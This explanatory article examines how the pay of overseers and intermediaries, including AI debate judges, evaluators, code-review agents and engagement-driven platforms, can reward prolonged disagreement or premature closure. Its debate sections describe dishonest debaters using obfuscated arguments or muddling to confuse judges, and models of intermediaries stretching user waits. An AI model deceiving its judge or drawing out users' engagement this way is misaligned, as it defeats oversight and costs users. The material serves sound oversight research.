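# Overseers and intermediaries whose income depends on continued disagreement

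## What does it mean for an overseer to be paid by disagreement?

An overseer is a person, firm or AI system that judges, tests or monitors another party's work. An intermediary, such as a credit-rating agency or an AI assistant, stands between people and the answers they want. Both usually earn money from this role, and the amount can depend on how long a question stays open, how many questions arise, or what the answer is. An overseer that earns more the longer other people disagree has a reason to let the disagreement continue. AI developers now rely on people, outside firms and other AI systems to check their models, so how these checkers are paid affects how much anyone can trust the results.

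*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple form of this arrangement. In an experiment at New York University, two people argued for opposite answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Both had access to the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. After each round, the judge wrote down a probability for each answer, then either asked for another round or ended the debate. Only the judge could end it. The judges earned an hourly wage that did not depend on whether they were right.

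If only the wage mattered, a judge in that position would do best to keep asking for more rounds. To counter this, the researchers scored judges on the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stopped with 70% on the correct answer scored about −0.51, and one more round had to raise that 70% to roughly 72.5% to offset the deduction. The score affected only a judge's place on a leaderboard, not how much money they received.

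The judges had a financial reason to prolong the debates and the power to do so, but they do not seem to have done it. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and in 33% of the wrong verdicts the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after switching answers, so the debaters never got to reply to the judge's final reasoning. This is weak evidence about the effect of hourly pay, because the study had no comparison group paid differently, the scoring gave judges a reason not to delay, and six of the nineteen participants belonged to the research team.

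### Four roles in AI

The judge in that experiment stood in for the overseer in debate, a method of AI oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, after which a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge can also be an AI model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this method, in which a judge decides which answer is correct, from the looser use of "debate" for several models that discuss a question and then vote.

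A red-team contractor is an outsider whom a developer hires to make a system fail, to find its faults before someone else does. Some contractors are paid a wage or a project fee, while others collect a bounty for each fault they find.

An evaluation vendor is an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do or how safe they are. SecureBio, for example, tests models for abilities relevant to biological threats and checks whether their safeguards work. It sometimes does this before a model is released, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise to a company's own testing.

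People bring questions to an AI assistant, which acts as an intermediary, and its maker earns money from subscriptions, metered use or advertising. The maker may therefore care about engagement (how often, how long or for how many turns people use the product), which is different from whether their questions get settled.

### Ways of paying

Six arrangements cover most of the pay in these roles.

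| Way of paying | How it works | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Per round | Pay grows with the length of one case, as with hourly wages or fees per turn | Long cases |
| Per dispute | A set fee for each case, whatever its length | Many cases, each of them short |
| Per finding | A fee for each fault found | A high count of faults, trivial ones included |
| Per interaction | Revenue grows with each message, conversation or unit of text | Frequent and lengthy use |
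| Flat fee | One sum for the whole job | Finishing with as little work as the client will accept |
| Contingent pay | Pay depends on the outcome | Whichever outcome pays |

The top two rows create opposite incentives within a case, though they are easy to confuse because both sound like earning from conflict. Dane Street, one of the firms that arbitrate medical-billing disputes in the United States, set a 2026 fee of $595 for a single dispute, according to Becker's *HHS certifies 16th IDR entity*. The firm earns $595 whether the file takes an hour or a week, so it gains by closing each file quickly and having many more to open. A lawyer paid by the hour earns more when a single file takes longer.

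A flat fee looks the same as a fee per dispute when there is only one dispute. Evenchik (2026) notes in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* that small construction disputes in the United States typically go to a single arbitrator on a fixed fee. The difference appears once the arbitrator can influence how many cases arrive, because each case then also helps attract the next.

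AI oversight offers a clear example of payment per interaction. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a service in which a team of AI agents looks for bugs in each proposed change to a company's software. Anthropic bills by the amount of text the agents process, on average $15–25 a review, and larger or more complex changes get more agents and a deeper read. Anthropic therefore earns more when its agents do more reviewing. The extra reviewing may also catch more bugs, so a customer cannot judge from the bill alone whether the last few dollars were worth spending.

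People who write about AI evaluation warn most explicitly about contingent pay. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that, to be independent, evaluators must at least avoid payments from the developer that depend on the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but acknowledges that this is difficult in practice because many of the experts own equity in those companies. Equity works much like contingent pay, because an auditor who holds shares gains if a clean report raises the company's value, even when the contract doesn't tie pay to the result.

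### Delay and early closure

These arrangements create two opposed interests. An overseer or intermediary has an interest in delay when it gains from keeping a question open after more work has stopped being worthwhile for the user. Long cases are often long for good reason, and a tenth round that changes a wrong verdict is not delay. An overseer or intermediary has an interest in early closure when it gains from declaring a question settled before the evidence warrants it, often in the payer's favour.

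Which of the two appears depends largely on who pays and on who can decide, or strongly influence, when a case ends. The New York judges were paid by the hour and had full control over when a case ended, which gave them an interest in delay, at least when another hour's wage was worth more to them than the hour. Without that control, a judge on the same wage could do little to prolong a case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) fixed its debates at three rounds, so a judge could not have extended one however much the next hour paid. Code review falls between these two cases. Anthropic's system determines how deep each review goes, while the customer chooses which projects to cover and can cap monthly spending.

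When a developer pays for its own evaluation, an evaluator that hopes to be hired again and knows the developer has a launch date gains by finishing on time with a reassuring answer. Credit ratings, for which the borrower usually pays the agency, are the best-known case. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that regulators let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot obtain a pass by withholding information. That seems right as a guard against ending an evaluation too early, but it would need some care if the evaluator also bills by the hour, since a finding of "insufficient evidence" justifies more hours.

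One overseer can have both interests at once. An arbiter who is paid a set fee per dispute wants to finish each case quickly, but also wants new disputes to keep coming.

### When the overseer is an AI system

An AI judge has no income and gains nothing from a longer case. Saying it has an "interest" in continued disagreement could mean that its training rewarded it for prolonging disagreement, or that its operator earns more revenue when disagreement continues.

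In some systems the judge has no reward either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Only the debaters were rewarded. If six of eight sampled judge votes accepted a solution, for example, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge could not learn to prolong a case, because training never altered it and the protocol fixed the number of turns. Such a judge can still be wrong, and debaters can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

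Other developers do train their judges, and the details of the reward then work like a pay rule. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model, built at Amazon, that writes out a discussion among several imagined evaluators before giving its verdict. Its reward has four components: a correct outcome, genuine deliberation, efficiency, and the right format. The efficiency component scores whether holding or skipping the discussion helped, and its heaviest penalty is for discussions that turned a correct initial majority into a wrong verdict. If the designers had rewarded only the amount of discussion, the reward would have worked much like payment per round.

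The operator's revenue is a separate matter, because an AI judge whose training did not reward disagreement can still be run by a company that bills by the word. The American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in November 2025. According to AAA-ICDR (2025), the parties first check that the system has understood their submissions, and a human arbitrator then revises the outcome where necessary and authorises it before issuing the award. The software earns nothing from this, so any financial interest belongs to the association and its arbitrators. The places to look for it are their fees and the settings they choose for the system.

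### The Shirky principle

The suspicion that problem-solvers of all kinds keep their problems alive is popularly called the Shirky Principle. Barry Popik's *Institutions will try to preserve the problem* traces the sentence "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution" to a talk by the technology writer Clay Shirky at the South by Southwest conference in Austin in March 2010. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, named the principle the following month in *The Shirky Principle*, a post on his blog, The Technium. His main example was trade unions. He argued that they arose in answer to management and now help to keep it in place, because companies feel they need managers to offset the unions.

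Effectiviology's *The Shirky Principle* points out that Kelly's post contains three versions of the claim. In Shirky's sentence, institutions "try" to preserve the problem, which suggests intent. Kelly himself says they often do so "inadvertently". Elsewhere he writes that every entity tends to prolong the problem it is solving, without mentioning intent. These differences affect what would count as evidence against the principle, which Kelly does not specify. A problem may persist because the institution protects it or because the problem is hard. An institution may also earn more by solving a problem than by prolonging it.

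When people are paid per finding, evidence of their motives sometimes turns up anyway. Effectiviology quotes a historian's account of Hanoi around 1902, where the French colonial administration paid one cent for every rat tail. Officials soon noticed live rats without tails in the streets, and health inspectors later found people raising rats for the bounty.

### Incentive and conduct

Most cases offer no evidence as clear as a tailless rat that an interest has influenced someone's conduct. Medicine has long faced this problem, and the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, whether or not the interest actually sways anyone. Saying that a doctor has a conflict is therefore a judgment about the situation, not the doctor. The definition doesn't depend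 on motives because outsiders can seldom establish why a professional made a particular decision, and trying to find out would be slow and intrusive.

Any overseer should therefore be tested in two ways, and the result of one test does not settle the other. The first test is whether the pay rule rewards delay (or, in the opposite case, early closure), which a careful reader can usually tell from the contract and the rules on stopping. The second is whether there is evidence that conduct changed, which requires a comparison, such as with similar overseers under different pay or with a fresh opinion on the same cases.

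Under the US No Surprises Act, arbitration firms settle medical payment disputes between insurers and out-of-network providers, and they also decide whether each dispute is eligible for the process. According to AHIP (2025), the health insurers' trade association, the firms must refund their fee when they rule a dispute ineligible. If so, they have a financial incentive to rule disputes eligible.

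The evidence on arbiters' conduct is much less clear. *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*, by Hoadley, Watts and colleagues, reports that officials had expected about 17,000 disputes a year. CMS, the federal agency that publishes the figures, counted 1,372,563 in the second half of 2025 alone in its *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, but providers, not arbiters, file nearly all of them. The share that arbiters ruled ineligible fell from about 69% in the first half of 2022 to 19% in the second half of 2025. Arbiters protecting their fees could produce that fall, but it could equally result from better screening and more experienced filers, which is roughly how CMS explains it. AHIP's member survey found that insurers considered 39% of 2024 disputes ineligible while arbiters rejected only 17%, but the 39% is the insurers' own count, and they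 pay when they lose. Hoadley and colleagues leave open two explanations, confusion about the rules and misaligned incentives for the arbiters.

Insurers have taken related complaints to court, so far without success. HFMA's *New data on No Surprises Act IDR cases show providers won often* reports a Georgia case in which Judge Thomas Thrash found it "highly improbable" that providers and arbiters had joined in a vast conspiracy to defraud the insurer. Appeals are under way or announced in the dismissed cases. The Georgia ruling addressed an alleged conspiracy, but a fee rule could sway arbiters without one. Each could lean slightly towards accepting doubtful cases without coordinating with others or even noticing. To test for this, the government could pay arbiters the same fee whether they accept or reject a case and see whether the share ruled ineligible changes. Or it could have other arbiters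 decide a sample of the same files again without knowing the original result.

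## When does keeping a question open pay?

An overseer paid per round earns money from an extra round, but the round also takes effort, may crowd out other work, and may drive away a client who notices that it was needless. The inequality below compares the payment with these drawbacks. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Let w be the pay for one round and c the cost of the effort that goes into it. In the same time the overseer could earn v, after effort, on other work. The client notices a needless round with probability q, and the overseer then loses L, mostly in future business. One more needless round pays when

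w − c − v > qL

Suppose that w is 1,000, c is 400 and L is 20,000.

| Situation | Gain from the round (w − c − v) | Expected loss (qL) | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work (v = 0), q = 2% | 600 | 400 | Yes, by 200 |
| Full queue (v = 600), q = 2% | 0 | 400 | No |
| No other work (v = 0), q = 5% | 600 | 1,000 | No |

For an overseer with no other work lined up, keeping a question open stops paying once the client catches just 3% of needless rounds. An overseer who is caught loses the profit on about 33 rounds, so a one-in-33 chance of being caught cancels the gain from a needless round.

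Spare capacity matters just as much. An overseer with a one-in-three chance of filling the time with other work has an expected v of 200 and breaks even at a detection rate of 2%. A firm can therefore have an interest in delaying the same contract in a slack month but not in a busy one. A study that finds no padding among busy overseers is thus weak evidence about idle ones.

A needless round may also cost less to produce than a useful one, which raises the margin. A reviewer who mostly restates the previous round might spend 100 on the new one instead of 400. The gain is then 900, so the needless round pays if the chance of detection is below 4.5%.

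All of this assumes the overseer decides when to stop. If the client has to approve each further round, and a refused request arouses as much suspicion as a granted one, asking is worthwhile for the overseer in the top row only if the client approves more than two times in three.

Detection is often weak because oversight is a credence good, a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it was needed. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. Similarly, a client who pays for six rounds of review and receives a sound verdict cannot tell whether four would have produced the same one.

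Detection probably gets easier as needless rounds accumulate. If q starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with each needless round, the overseer with no other work gains 200 on the first, breaks even on the second and loses 200 on the third. Under those assumptions, the inequality implies a little padding in many cases rather than a few cases that never end.

It also counts only money. The New York University judges had no client to lose, so the right-hand side was close to zero for them, yet they do not seem to have prolonged their debates. Boredom, pride and a place on the leaderboard can all outweigh an hour's pay, at least when the pay is modest.

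### When the overseer earns a fee per case

An overseer paid per dispute loses c + v on each needless round and earns more by having more cases.

An overseer paid per case can earn more by splitting cases. Suppose the fee is 1,000 per case and a case takes 400 worth of effort. If the overseer can treat a quarrel over two invoices as two cases, each might take only 250, because the facts overlap. Profit rises from 600 to 1,500. This depends on the overseer's power to decide what counts as a case, and a client who watches only how long each case takes will see nothing wrong. Similarly, an overseer that leaves a point unsettled may collect a second fee when the case is reopened, for a file it has already read.

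The overseer can also attract new disputes by ruling so vaguely that nobody can predict the next result, or by favouring whichever side decides to file. The gain depends on who receives the extra cases. If sixteen firms share new cases equally, a firm whose rulings generate one more dispute can expect a sixteenth of the 600 profit, or 37.50, while a sole provider would keep all of it. Competing arbiters therefore have less reason than a monopolist to generate disputes, although all of them gain if the total grows.

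### When the user can walk away

The client in the inequality either notices or doesn't. Users of a search engine, a news feed or a consultant can also leave, so an intermediary that earns its income from their attention has to give them a reason to stay. Economists have built formal models of this problem in which an intermediary controls how information reaches a user over time, and the user decides when to stop and act. The intermediary cares only about how long the decision takes, not what the user decides.

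*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) gives an example in which a user must choose between two actions, each equally likely to be right. The right one is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so a guess is worth 0 on average. Each unit of time spent waiting lowers the user's payoff by 2. The user can absorb information only at a limited rate, so the intermediary can send weak signals often or strong signals rarely, but not strong signals often.

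A user who could choose the signal would take one that is right about 73% of the time and act as soon as it arrived. The average wait would be 0.11 units of time, and the user would gain about 0.24 after subtracting the loss from waiting. If the intermediary chooses instead, it can offer a rarer signal that is right about 92% of the time. The average wait then rises to 0.40 units and the user's gain falls to 0.02. That is still better than guessing, so the user stays. The intermediary can make the signal slightly rarer and more accurate still, until the wait is nearly four times what the user would have chosen and the gain is zero.

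The same reasoning holds well beyond the example. As long as the user has anything to gain by staying, the intermediary can lengthen the wait, and it does so until the user is indifferent between staying and leaving immediately. The user therefore ends up no better off than with no information, despite learning a good deal and being free to leave at any moment. So heavy use of a service is poor evidence that it benefits its users.

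The example also shows why beliefs end up extreme. The user would have been content to act at 73% certainty, but leaves at 92%. That belief is extreme but not mistaken, because a signal that strong is right 92% of the time. However, the user has spent extra time becoming more certain than the decision warranted. Hébert and Zhong loosely compare this to the "rabbit holes" that recommendation systems draw people into.

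They attribute the loss to the intermediary collecting attention instead of money. If it could charge money for a fixed plan of information, it would offer the plan the user likes best, because the user would pay the most for it. An intermediary that collects attention can raise its income only by changing the information itself.

In the March 2026 version of *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026), the intermediary's best plan depends on which kinds of attention earn it money. If all attention does, as when adverts appear beside everything the user reads, the best plan is still narrow and deep. If only attention to irrelevant material does, as with clicks on adverts, the best plan is broad and noisy, mixing sponsored content with just enough useful information to hold the user. Two services that both "maximise engagement" can therefore fail their users in different ways.

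### How much freedom the intermediary needs

The user's gain falls to zero only because the intermediary can shape the information almost at will. In an extension to their 2022 model, Hébert and Zhong require the user's beliefs to move smoothly, which rules out rare, decisive signals. Under certain conditions, the interests of the user and the intermediary then coincide, and the user keeps the whole gain.

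*The Optimal Level of Consultation* (Zhai, 2025) studies a seller who has less freedom and charges money by the hour. Of these models, it is the closest to payment per round. The seller sets the precision of the advice once, at the start, and greater precision costs the seller nothing. The client then watches a noisy stream of evidence, pays a constant fee while it runs, and stops when confident enough.

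The seller gives the worst advice to the client who is most uncertain. A client at 50–50 has the most to learn and will put up with slow progress, while a client who is already fairly sure will leave unless the advice is informative. The quality of the advice therefore rises as the client's initial belief moves away from 50–50 in either direction. With the same stakes as before, 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, Zhai's formulas imply that the 50–50 client stops at about 86% certainty, pays about 0.27 in fees and comes out about 0.46 ahead. An immediate, certain answer would have been worth 1, so this client loses about half the possible gain to slow advice, whereas the client in the attention models loses all of it.

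The pattern also requires the seller to know what each client initially believes. Otherwise, offering a menu of services doesn't help, because every client ranks the options the same way, by how much precision they get per unit of fee. The seller then does best by offering one standard service, which clients who are already fairly sure don't buy.

Few overseers have even this much freedom. A debate judge doesn't know the answer and so can't reveal it gradually, which means the simple inequality describes the judge's position better than the attention models do. Those models fit intermediaries that know more than their users and decide what to show them next.

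### A little at a time, or all at once

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022), in *Attention Capture*, drop the limit on how fast the user can absorb information. The user's payoff is the value of the decision minus a fixed amount for each period of waiting. The intermediary's payoff can be anything that rises with the time the user stays. The user again ends with no gain, but eventually learns the full truth. The extreme beliefs in Hébert and Zhong's model therefore depend on the limit on attention, while the user's lack of gain does not.

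In one of their examples, the user initially thinks a claim has a one-in-three chance of being true. Learning the truth is worth 1/3 to the user and each period of waiting takes away 1/9, so no plan can hold this user for more than three periods on average. The intermediary can still choose how to spread the wait. If each further period is worth less to it than the last, it does best to reveal nothing until period three and then everything. If each further period is worth more, it does best to give the full answer with the same probability in each period, so that a few users stay very long. Koh and Sanguanmoo liken this second plan to a streaming service that shows an unskippable advert, then either delivers what the user came for or shows another advert. A user who has sat through one advert may reasonably sit through the next, because the time already spent can't be recovered.

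The relative patience of the two sides also determines the same choice. The December 2024 version of *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes the best plan as a function of how the two sides value time.

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0, and the value of the decision shrinks by 10% a minute. The user starts at 50–50, so acting now is worth 0.5. The user will wait up to 6.9 minutes for a certain answer at a fixed time, because by then 1 has shrunk to 0.5. The user will also accept an answer that arrives at random at a rate of 10% a minute, for which the average wait is 10 minutes. Random timing holds the user longer on average because someone who discounts the future cares little about extra minutes at the end of an already long wait.

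The intermediary earns 1 for each minute of attention and discounts later minutes at its own rate. If it is more patient than the user, discounting at 5% a minute, the random plan is worth 6.7 and the fixed date 5.9, so it does better with an answer that might come at any moment. If it is less patient, discounting at 20% a minute, the random plan is worth only 3.3 and the fixed date 3.75, because much of the random plan's advantage comes from long waits, which it barely values. It then does better to stay silent until the fixed date and reveal everything at once.

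Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, finds a similar result in a different setting, where a manager knows how valuable a task is and wants a worker to keep at it. When the passage of time reveals nothing by itself, a manager who is less patient than the worker discloses nothing for as long as possible and then discloses everything. A more patient manager does as well with a single message at the start as with disclosure spread over time.

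These calculations assume that both sides begin with the same estimate. When they disagree, the intermediary often does best to start with signals that favor the user's view, which economists call catering to the bias. Suppose the user thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and the intermediary thinks 50%. The intermediary offers to confirm the claim soon if it is true, and otherwise to stay silent for now. The user sees an 80% chance of a quick answer and agrees to wait. The intermediary thinks the chance is only 50%, so it expects the user to stay longer than the user expects to. The intermediary can do this without saying anything false, because it controls only the order in which the user learns true information.

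Some intermediaries are paid for the outcome as well as for time, like a law firm that charges by the hour and adds a bonus for winning. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that such a firm should either act as though it were paid only for time, or reveal nothing until a fixed date and then present whatever is most persuasive. This result applies when the choice is between two actions and the total payment is the sum of the two parts.

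When someone is paid for both the outcome and the delay, the way those payments interact can affect which evidence they look for. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) considers a prosecutor who gains from both convictions and long trials. If a long trial is worth more when it ends in conviction, the prosecutor should look for an alibi, because each day without one makes the jury only a little surer of guilt, so the conviction comes late. A prosecutor who prefers quick convictions should look for fingerprints.

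### Does the intermediary have to keep its word?

A fixed answer date keeps the user from leaving only if the user believes the intermediary will meet it. In the three-period example, the intermediary would like to break its promise in period three and stall for a fourth. Most of these models start by assuming that it cannot, because it has committed to a plan in advance. Few real intermediaries make such commitments, so the results would apply to few real cases if they depended on this assumption.

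An intermediary that wants only attention can usually be held to its promise if it reveals information gradually. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's repaired version of the three-period plan, the user's belief moves to either 7/9 or 2/9 after one period and to 8/9 or 1/9 after two, and the user learns the truth after three. At 8/9, a user who acts at once has an expected loss of 1/9, exactly what the user loses by waiting one more period. The intermediary can't take back what it has already revealed, so the user would leave if it tried to stall beyond period three, and this forces it to keep its promise.

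Hébert and Zhong reach the same conclusion with a different argument. In their model, the intermediary's best plan never offers the user more than the minimum needed to stay, so the intermediary has no generous promise to break. In the 2026 version, they add that a credible plan keeps the user exactly as uncertain as at the start until a decisive signal arrives. A user who became surer would leave, while one who became less sure would have more to gain from staying, and the intermediary would be tempted to take that extra gain.

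Koh and colleagues extend the finding to an intermediary with any preferences, but two other papers show that it has limits. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models an adviser who wants a decision maker to hold off. The adviser's best plan is to promise full disclosure after a delay. If the adviser can't commit to that plan, the promise is believable only when the adviser's bias is small. An adviser with a larger bias has to release information a little at a time.

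In *Accelerator and Brake*, Chen and Liu (2026) consider an adviser who wants some delay but not too much, like a supervisor who hopes a student will persist with a project but not follow it into a dead end. If the student would otherwise give up too early, the supervisor cannot carry out the best plan without committing to it. In both papers, the decision maker also receives news that the adviser doesn't control, which may be why promises matter more in them. Many consultants are in a similar position to the supervisor, since they want the current job to last until the next one starts, but no longer.

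None of these results covers an intermediary that lies. Koh and colleagues still require the intermediary to commit for an instant at a time, so each signal has to be what it appears to be. Their model excludes an adviser who can invent evidence or declare a settled question open. With such an adviser, users could lose more, or they could stop listening.

### Users who misjudge what they will get

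The users in these models understand the intermediary's plan, update their beliefs correctly and leave as soon as staying stops being worthwhile. Because they can always leave at once, they never expect to do worse than they would with no information. Real users of a news feed may not behave this way. Someone who overrates what the next page will bring could stay too long and end up worse off than with no information.

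In Hébert and Zhong's model, a user may value information because of a mistaken belief about its usefulness, or because they enjoy it. The mathematics is unchanged, but the user with the mistaken belief expects only to break even and in fact loses. Hébert and Zhong also cite Kleinberg and colleagues, who attribute the time people spend on platforms from which they feel they gain little to preferences that are inconsistent over time. This explanation does not require such careful planning by the platform. Both explanations predict heavy use with little benefit, so one cannot distinguish them by observing that pattern. A user who could turn to a rival intermediary, however, would be able to keep some of the gain.

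These results are theorems, and they don't show whether any actual adviser or platform behaves this way. Zhai proposes a test but doesn't run it. The test would look for worse advice to uncertain clients. Long consultations with these clients aren't evidence of the behavior, because they take longest to decide even when their advice is as good as everyone else's. Zhai suggests using the consultant's seniority as a measure of quality and checking whether undecided clients get junior staff more often than clients who lean strongly either way. Seniority is a rough measure, since a firm might also send its partners to the clients with the most money at stake, and the test would have to account for that.

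## Do judges and debaters in AI debate gain from a longer debate?

Most debate protocols, including the original 2018 proposal, fix or cap the number of turns, so a judge paid by the hour can gain little from delay. The main exception is a 2023 experiment at New York University, where only the judge could end a session. Michael and colleagues adopted this rule after pilot debates that continued until both debaters agreed to stop. Although a losing debater could have prolonged these debates, they often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated the strength of the case they had made. Debaters also sometimes repeated the same points, unsure whether they had answered them.

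### The New York University experiment

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of a typical story. Most of the 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were undergraduates from the university's debate team.

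The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and the judge again decided when to stop. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to expose a lie that the judge in a consultancy would have to uncover alone.

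### When a judge should stop

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Each extra round took 0.05 points off the judges' scores but earned them more money, because they were paid by the hour.

Money aside, a judge should continue when the next round will probably improve the first term by more than 0.05. The scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, so a judge who is 80% sure should report 80%. That judge has an 80% chance of scoring log₂(0.8), or −0.32, and a 20% chance of scoring log₂(0.2), or −2.32, for an average of −0.72.

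Suppose one more round would leave the judge 95% sure with probability two-thirds, and back at 50% with probability one-third. The expected score is −0.29 at 95% and −1 at 50%, so the average after the round is −0.52. The round adds about 0.20 points and takes away 0.05, so the judge should continue. For a judge who is already 98% sure, a round that is equally likely to end at 99% or 97% adds only about 0.004 points, which is less than the 0.05 it takes away, so that judge should stop.

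If the wage for another round is worth f points to the judge, the judge gains by continuing whenever f plus the expected improvement exceeds the 0.05 deduction. The judge at 98% would continue once f passed about 0.046. If f is above 0.05, the judge gains even from a round that conveys nothing.

The experiment had no exchange rate between leaderboard points and dollars. If, for example, a judge would give up $20 for one more point, the 0.05-point deduction would be equivalent to losing $1, while ten more minutes at $18 an hour would bring in $3. The judge would still have to subtract the effort of judging and the value of the time, as in the general condition for profitable delay, but a leaderboard penalty could easily be too small to offset an hourly wage.

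The session lengths are hard to interpret as evidence on this question. Michael and colleagues measured how much judges learned in bits, where one bit is the gain from 50% to certainty of the right answer. In debates between people, judges gained an average of 0.09 bits a round, more than the deduction for each round. They gained 0.01 bits or less a round when the adviser was human, or when GPT-4 was the adviser or both debaters. Yet those sessions lasted about four rounds on average, and the judges' average scores fell below the −1 they would have received by reporting 50% at the outset.

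Judges who cared mainly about their wages would hold long sessions like these. But participants under the same pay rule ended debates between people much sooner, so wages can't be the whole explanation. Michael and colleagues attribute the long sessions to GPT-4's failure to supply new quotations and to the human advisers' skill at deception. The judges may also have expected each new round to be more useful than it was.

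### Judges who stopped too early

In debates between people, judges more clearly made the opposite mistake of ending the debate too soon. Of about two dozen wrong verdicts, a third came too soon, which is only about eight debates. In roughly six of those eight, the judge had stopped after a single round.

The researchers thought they had set the deduction low enough to prevent this. They calculated that a judge at 90% confidence would benefit from another round if it raised their confidence by just two percentage points. They later suggested that they had overlooked the time and effort of judging, which, like the deduction, makes each extra round less worthwhile.

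Overconfidence probably contributed as well. When judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who reports 98% confidence expects to lose 0.14 points on average, but actually loses about 0.70 if right only 88% of the time. Such a judge expects to gain almost nothing from another round, so even a much smaller deduction would not change the decision to stop.

Michael and colleagues suggest either increasing the reward for being right or requiring an extra round after the first and after any change of answer. The required round looks better suited to overconfident judges, because it doesn't depend on how much they expect to learn.

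### What a losing debater gains

Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, with no deduction for the length of the debate. The researchers worried that a deduction would encourage a debater who expected to lose to argue badly and lose sooner. For example, a debater whose answer stands at 10% scores −3.32. With a deduction of 0.05 a round, that debater would do just as well by falling to about 8% immediately as by holding at 10% for six more rounds. The judge would then lose the benefit of a serious opponent.

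Even if continuing carries no deduction, a losing debater doesn't gain from length alone. Suppose another round is equally likely to raise the judge's confidence in the debater's answer from 10% to 15% or lower it to 5%. The debater's expected score falls from −3.32 to −3.53, because a logarithmic score loses more from the drop than it gains from the rise. A debater defending a false answer should also expect an attentive judge to move towards the truth as evidence accumulates.

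Confusion helps the losing debater much more. If the judge gives a debater's side a 10% probability, and the debater can muddle the issue until the judge retreats to 50%, the debater's score rises from −3.32 to −1. A longer debate helps that debater if it provides more chances to do this. The judge can limit the damage by ending the debate, but if the judge is still confused when it ends, the losing debater gets the higher score.

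### Obfuscated arguments

The best-known way to create such confusion is an obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning with an error that nobody in the debate can find. Barnes and Christiano reported the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debates with human judges and debaters, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though the honest debater could not show where it failed.

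The problem arises in recursive debate, where one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other chooses one of them to examine further. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that claims are split because a full argument that a human could check may be far too long for an AI system to produce. The debate therefore follows only one path through the argument, down to a claim small enough for the judge to check.

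*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this can fail, using the question of whether a very large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false but can't say which.

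More rounds can make it harder for an honest debater to win. Suppose each false claim splits into ten parts, only one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. An honest debater who picks at random has a one-in-ten chance of following the error through one split and a one-in-a-thousand chance of following it through three. Once the honest debater picks a true part, everything below it may also be true, in which case the dishonest debater wins.

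Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in the New York study. The debaters could quote directly from the story, and the judge could ask them questions. The questions being debated may also have been too easy, since quotations covering an average of 3.5% of the story were enough to decide a debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing who has to find the error. One debater, the prover, still divides the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then selects a part for the next round and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. The prover gains only if it names the direction of the estimator's error correctly. Its gain is proportional to the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same amount.

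In the example with ten parts, the estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably select a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, that round's estimate is off by at most 0.01. The prover therefore earns very little by hiding an error that neither side can find.

The protocol fixes the number of rounds in advance, but the available reward grows with each round. This growth lets an honest prover later win back points lost to a lying estimator, because the lie is eventually checked against an honest probability or a human judgment. It might also give a debater a strong reason to add rounds, but the fixed number prevents that.

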